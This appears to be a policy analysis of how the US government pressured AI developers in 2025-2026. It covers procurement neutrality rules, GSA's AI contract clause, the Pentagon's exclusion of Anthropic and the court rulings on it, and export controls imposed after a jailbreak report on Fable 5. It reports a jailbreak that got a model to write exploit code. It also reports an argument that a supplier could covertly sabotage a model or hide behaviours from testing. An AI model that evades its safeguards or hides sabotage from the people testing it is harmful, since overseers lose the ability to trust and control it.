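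### The order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 Trump used federal purchasing to influence how AI models answer questions. His executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

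If a supplier breaks these terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. In practice, the two are harder to separate because a developer may train one model for both markets, so the government's terms could also affect private customers. The developer could limit this effect by giving its government version different instructions.

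The White House budget office explained in December 2025 how agencies should apply the order. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), they must ask suppliers for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way to report biased answers

Leading developers already publish most of this, so complying costs them little.

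Agencies can also ask for more, such as bias test results or details of any changes a company made to comply with foreign regulation, which could include the EU's AI Act. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Hickok (2026) argues that the guidance demands too little because it lets suppliers evaluate themselves and provides weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Suppliers may be more concerned about its vagueness. No test of whether a model favours an ideology is generally accepted, so an official who wants to pressure a company has wide discretion to find a breach.

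### The GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, tried to turn these principles into a standard clause. It circulated a first draft in January 2026, another in March and a formal proposal on 17 June, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond neutrality. It would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", a demand also at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would also have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of their makers' policies, and required suppliers to use only American AI with no foreign components.

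JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* calls the draft a departure from GSA's efforts over about a decade to match commercial software terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a trade group, complained that GSA had not defined the "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" the clause covered. It also warned that agencies could lose access to new technology and become less secure.

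GSA conceded much of this in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the revision limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and protected trade secrets. Companies still objected. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to issue it and that a platform could not take responsibility for other companies' models. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, argued that the rule put duties on publishers of open models who might never handle government data. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that some companies warned they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts.

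GSA issued the final clause around the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. The table shows how the main terms changed.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Banned | Suppliers must use American-run models as far as possible | Some foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for open-source components and fully open models |
| Neutrality | No favouring of "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | Same rule without the example | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
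| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs | No cap | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The companies gained most on liability and on the scope of the clause. Suppliers no longer have to apply the clause to AI they use only internally, and they generally have to pass it on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for that approach in its comments. Much of the language about ideology is also gone, although the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

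The government gained a broader right to suspend a model. It could already end most contracts for convenience, but suspension is quicker and can put pressure on a supplier without ending the relationship. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, the clause also overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service. Some companies welcomed the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

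After taking comments on two drafts, GSA put the clause into effect as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that does not need formal rulemaking first. It plans to make a formal rule later, with another round of public comment, but has not set a date. This is close to what Cortez thought tolerable, a short informal step towards a binding rule.

### How much the government spends

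*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 federal AI contracts in 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them and could spend up to $91.8 billion if they used every option. A supplier can rely only on the committed amount, since an agency can cancel a contract before spending the rest, as the Defense Department did with Microsoft's JEDI cloud contract in 2021.

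IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the Pentagon's share of the potential value of federal AI contracts at 98.9%, which leaves about $1 billion for all other agencies. The Pentagon had 254 AI contracts in 2022 and 1,319 in 2026, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*. The neutrality guidance exempts national security systems, so it has the least force over military purchases, although it does apply to the Pentagon's ordinary office software.

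These sums are small for the largest suppliers. If Alphabet had received the entire $7.2 billion in one year, the money would have added less than 2% to its 2025 revenue of $403 billion. Palantir depends far more on federal sales, since the US government provided about 42% of its revenue in 2024.

Frontier AI companies also earn most of their money from customers other than the federal government. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on OpenAI in one year, that would have equalled only about 1.5% of the company's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. OpenAI would have lost revenue overall if a contract condition had driven away more than $200 million of its other business that year.

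OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted government customers, and in August 2025 each offered federal agencies a year's use of its chatbot for $1. They may have hoped that agencies would come to depend on their products and pay more later, or that federal approval would reassure private customers. If private customers follow the government's lead, a company that loses federal approval could lose much more than its federal contracts.

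## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's approval in early 2026, after it refused a contract term the department wanted all its AI suppliers to accept. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's Claude models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. By early December 2026, one court had struck down most of these measures, and another had upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon work. The court papers call the Department of Defense the Department of War, the name it has used since September 2025.

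### The demand and the refusal

American military and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But the military terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects a target and attacks it without a human decision.

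In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

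Tension increased after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

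Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

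At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, under two laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

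### Two laws on supply chain risk

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress gave the courts different roles under the two laws. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the newer law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
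| Origin | Defence legislation for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology used by federal agencies more broadly |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | "Any person" may do the same, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
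| Main safeguard | The secretary must consult officials and explain to Congress why milder measures would not work | The agency must let the supplier respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Effect on contractors | They may not use the supplier's products in work on those systems | They may not use the supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work |

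Neither law covers a contractor's work outside the Pentagon. A company that makes parts for the Pentagon could still use Claude to answer emails from its civilian customers. Hegseth's post went much further and, taken literally, applied even to Amazon and Google, which hold Pentagon cloud contracts and supply Anthropic with computing power.

Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and the government would not agree to a court order blocking it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A contractor might therefore drop Claude even if its lawyers thought the order was invalid.

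### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under § 3252. Her injunction still let the Pentagon stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by ordinary means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She also entered final judgment and vacated the designation, according to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026). She rejected a claim that Trump had usurped Congress's powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to appeal.

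The government's evidence consisted mainly of a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote it on Monday 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation and the day before Hegseth made the designation formal. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, supplied it instead. The record contained no discussion of any milder measures the Pentagon had considered, though § 3252 requires the secretary to describe such measures to Congress.

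Michael's main technical claim also failed. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users ask. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

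Lin concluded that § 3252 covers hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, which an adversary would not normally do. She also held that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to due process by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. That court had faulted the Pentagon for labelling Hesai a Chinese military company without first hearing its side.

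### The dispute over "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion under § 4713 while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

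On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion by 2 to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. On his reading, a company "manipulates" a product by designing it to refuse a function. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

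Anthropic replied that it has no kill switch. Katsas answered that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic decides how to train each one. He also said that Claude's restrictions had already blocked requests from government users. Lin had found one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, unimportant. The agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The two disputed restrictions were also purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

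Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress used "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She relied on the other terms in the same list, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

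The differences between the two laws support Katsas. The 2018 law replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. The majority could therefore say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252 and still rule the other way.

But his reading is so broad that every leading AI developer could meet the definition, since they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. The main remaining limit would be the secretary's own judgment that excluding a company is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. Henderson's reading sets a firmer limit, and the Pentagon could still decline to buy a product with restrictions it disliked.

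The majority was also more forgiving about procedure, holding that the Pentagon could act first and hear from Anthropic afterwards. It considered any mistake about notice harmless because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's evidence, responded, and failed to change Hegseth's mind. This is the weaker part of the ruling. Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final, so his later refusal to reconsider is poor evidence that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

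### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

The two courts also reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted, although they relied on almost the same sequence of events. Both accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the department kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. Katsas acknowledged Hegseth's "pungent" language, including "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling", but thought his post was still about the refusal.

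Lin emphasised that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and that the private talks had stayed polite. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers had reported the dispute, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael wrote in his memo that one reason for the designation was that Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that a dispute over contract terms involved no protected speech. Lin rejected this, citing NRA v. Vullo, the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on coercion.

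The courts applied different tests. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to show that it would have done the same anyway. The courts also reviewed different actions, because only Lin had to consider Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, and the company would probably have lost that business even if it had refused without speaking publicly. The refusal is a much weaker explanation for why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for civilian work. Lin's account better fits the evidence on these broader measures. Henderson did not address the question because she thought the exclusion was unlawful under the statute.

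On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion under § 4713 remains in force until the court acts.

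### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has a serious argument for refusing Anthropic's terms. Elected leaders answer to voters for how the country fights, while a software supplier does not. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Terms like "mass surveillance" are also open to interpretation, and an officer in a crisis can't wait for lawyers on both sides to agree on what they mean. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions. If so, the company would have been deciding on individual operations, but his testimony is the only evidence of the offer.

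The Pentagon also can't fully inspect what it buys. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said of Claude at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing any supplier's AI may miss a tendency that appears only in unusual conditions. The Pentagon could reasonably worry more about a supplier that had just questioned a military operation, because a supplier that objects to a mission has more reason to build in such a tendency.

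These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but weaker reasons to label Anthropic a security threat. The company had told the Pentagon what it would not permit and had repeatedly offered to help the military move to a competitor. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon replaced it without excluding it from other work. A developer also knows where its own model is likely to fail. If a company that admits such weaknesses can lose all its military business, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about theirs, which could put soldiers at greater risk.

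The Pentagon's best reply is that ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from military systems, because contractors had built Claude into their products. Katsas thought Hegseth could choose a "clean break" rather than examine every use by every contractor. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules, which already restrict subcontracting with barred companies, could have dealt with the problem, and she noted that the Pentagon had never explained why they would not.

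Critics also see a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential, but the two can be partly reconciled. A military could find a tool so useful that it needs control over it, and for the same reason see danger in leaving that control with the supplier. The designation is harder to reconcile with Michael's optimism the next day about a deal. If he believed that Anthropic might sabotage its own models, a new contract clause would not have made them safe.

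### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, which the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes as an agreement to develop prototypes, was worth at most $100 million a year. The company had far more to lose from other customers. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most it could earn from the agreement in a year.

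Anthropic made that estimate while trying to win a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against it, and there were early signs of damage. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen".

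In the compliance model, most of L therefore came from contractors and customers. If the full measures would have cost Anthropic $3 billion, and the company saw a 20% chance that courts would uphold them, its expected loss from refusing would have been $600 million, three times the agreement's maximum value. The contractors were a chokepoint, like Apple and Google in the TikTok case. Many of them had alternatives to Claude, useful as it was, and considered the Pentagon too important a customer to lose.

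Anthropic refused anyway, which suggests that it expected yielding to cost it more than refusing, or that it valued its two restrictions for reasons other than money. It told the Pentagon that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Once Amodei had refused in public, giving in would also have lost the company the trust of staff and customers.

The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had continued to rise. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected the company since March. But the injunction never covered the exclusion under § 4713. MeriTalk explained in April that Anthropic could still work with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts. Its growth in those months is reasonable evidence that it can survive losing military work alone, but is little help in judging whether it could have survived the boycott Hegseth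 originally announced.

The courts removed most, but not all, of the threatened loss. Anthropic won its first injunction 27 days after Trump's post, far faster than Amazon resolved its dispute over the JEDI cloud contract. A smaller company might not have been able to pay for two lawsuits at once or keep its customers for even a month.

### Replacing Claude

At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. In a message to staff that The Information later published, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on as "safety theater". If the Pentagon accepted such a layer, it was willing to accept some limits on how a model behaves, though these may have been less restrictive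 than Anthropic's contract terms. Google's agreement for classified work, reported in April, gave the Pentagon another alternative.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. But their employers had little reason to refuse business that a competitor had just lost. A supplier that insists on limits has much less leverage over the government if another company will sell a comparable product without them.

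Removing Claude was slower than replacing Anthropic's contract. The government planned to keep using the product for months after officially labelling it a risk to national security. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the company's products from their systems. Hegseth's post also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the department was contradicting itself by demanding Claude for its own use while barring its contractors from using it.

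On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for defensive security work. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. Around the same time, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos. Being hard to replace brought Anthropic back into talks with the administration within two months, but it did not get the exclusion lifted or protect the company from other forms of pressure, such as the export controls that Washington imposed in June.

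There is no public sign that Anthropic has since dropped either restriction. The company made its concessions before the ultimatum, giving up most of its other limits on military use in private negotiations.

The exclusion may have a greater effect on other suppliers. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. CCIA, a technology lobby group that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. The effect on suppliers is hard to measure because those that quietly accept "any lawful use" to avoid a dispute leave no public record of having given in.

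## Export controls and government review of new AI models

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude and press its contractors to drop it, but it could not stop anyone else from using it. The Commerce Department had more leverage because it administers export controls. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that foreigners could not use the company's two newest models without a government licence. Anthropic shut both models down for every customer within five hours.

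When a company needs a licence to sell abroad, officials can ask for something in return for granting it. The Trump administration had already bargained this way with chipmakers.

### Nvidia's payments for export licences

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits, and the new requirement cost it $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for licences. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down.

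Nvidia had good reason to accept the deal, because it would pay $150 million on each $1 billion of sales but could sell nothing without a licence. The deal was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. But Nvidia, which had the clearest right to sue, also gained the most from the deal. The 15% payment also weakened the security argument for the controls, because it did not make the chips any less useful to a foreign army.

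The first agreement raised little money because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% share. The next month he put a 25% import tariff on such chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. This let the US government collect its share as a tax on imports instead of exports.

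### Executive Order 14409

Trump's first general policy on reviewing new AI models was voluntary. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft would have required a 90-day government review before a model's release. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". On 2 June he signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409.

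The order gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark would test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, rather than a civilian regulator. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials.

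Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret benchmark with the EU AI Act's public criteria. A developer can work out for itself whether it used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model, but not whether the model will pass a secret threshold.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The disclaimer limits what officials can do under the order but leaves their powers under other laws intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

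### Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic had already lost some of the government's trust. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing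 for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

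The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But after Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, she also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She said the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

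An administration official replied that other models did not reach Mythos's level. This is a reasonable basis for treating Anthropic differently, because jailbreaking a stronger model might unlock abilities that weaker models lack. The jailbreak Amazon reported apparently did not unlock such abilities, but officials could not be sure that a better one wouldn't.

### Why a ban on foreigners stopped everyone

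Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something it could previously export freely. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation needed for a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

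The licence requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The export control law allows civil penalties of more than $300,000 per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. If each foreign user counted as one violation, a mistake involving 10,000 of them could have cost Anthropic $3 billion. The company took both models offline by about 10 p.m.

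### Conflicting accounts of the warning

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The company had notified the government about the release several times and said nobody objected. In a third account, given publicly, White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

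In all of these accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal before they sent the letter, and Anthropic did not withdraw. The letter came more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call, so the company had longer than 90 minutes. However, the repair that eventually satisfied the government took about two weeks.

The real disagreement is over what Anthropic knew. It knew about the jailbreak because Amazon had told it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence, but also said the company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic may well have been surprised that officials considered this jailbreak a national security threat.

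Officials also gave different reasons for the order. Sacks wanted a jailbreak fixed, which Anthropic could do. Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic could do little to help meet that condition.

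In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the department had acted against, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

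### The terms of Anthropic's return

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

The government lifted the export controls in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after they took effect, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

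Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff, and a "significant" amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of these promises built on existing practice, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

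In return, it got no assurance that the government would not do this again. In the June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time".

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 while they worked on the review framework. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government.

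OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that sources also said Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval.

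OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In a post quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, the company wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that it saw complying as the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and he praised the government's technical skill (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

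The compliance model helps explain this choice. Suppose a new AI model would earn $20 million a day. Waiting 13 days would cost at most $260 million, and an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's would cost $360 million, so waiting made sense only if OpenAI thought a refusal was at least 72% likely to lead to a shutdown. But on 26 June nobody knew how long Anthropic's shutdown would last, because Lutnick's order had no end date. If OpenAI feared losing six months of sales, or $3.6 billion, a 7% chance of a shutdown was enough to justify waiting. The order therefore threatened other companies with much larger losses than it eventually caused Anthropic.

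### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework by the deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. It went through the text with selected companies at a meeting on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models (those customers can use but not download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, a developer must keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Several officials take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

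Companies had commented on a draft, but at the August meeting they could not scan or photograph the final version. Axios reported in September that those involved were essentially relying on memory. Smaller developers that the White House did not invite knew even less. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics' worry that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A place on the list of trusted partners is valuable because a company with early access to a powerful model can repair its software or build products before its competitors.

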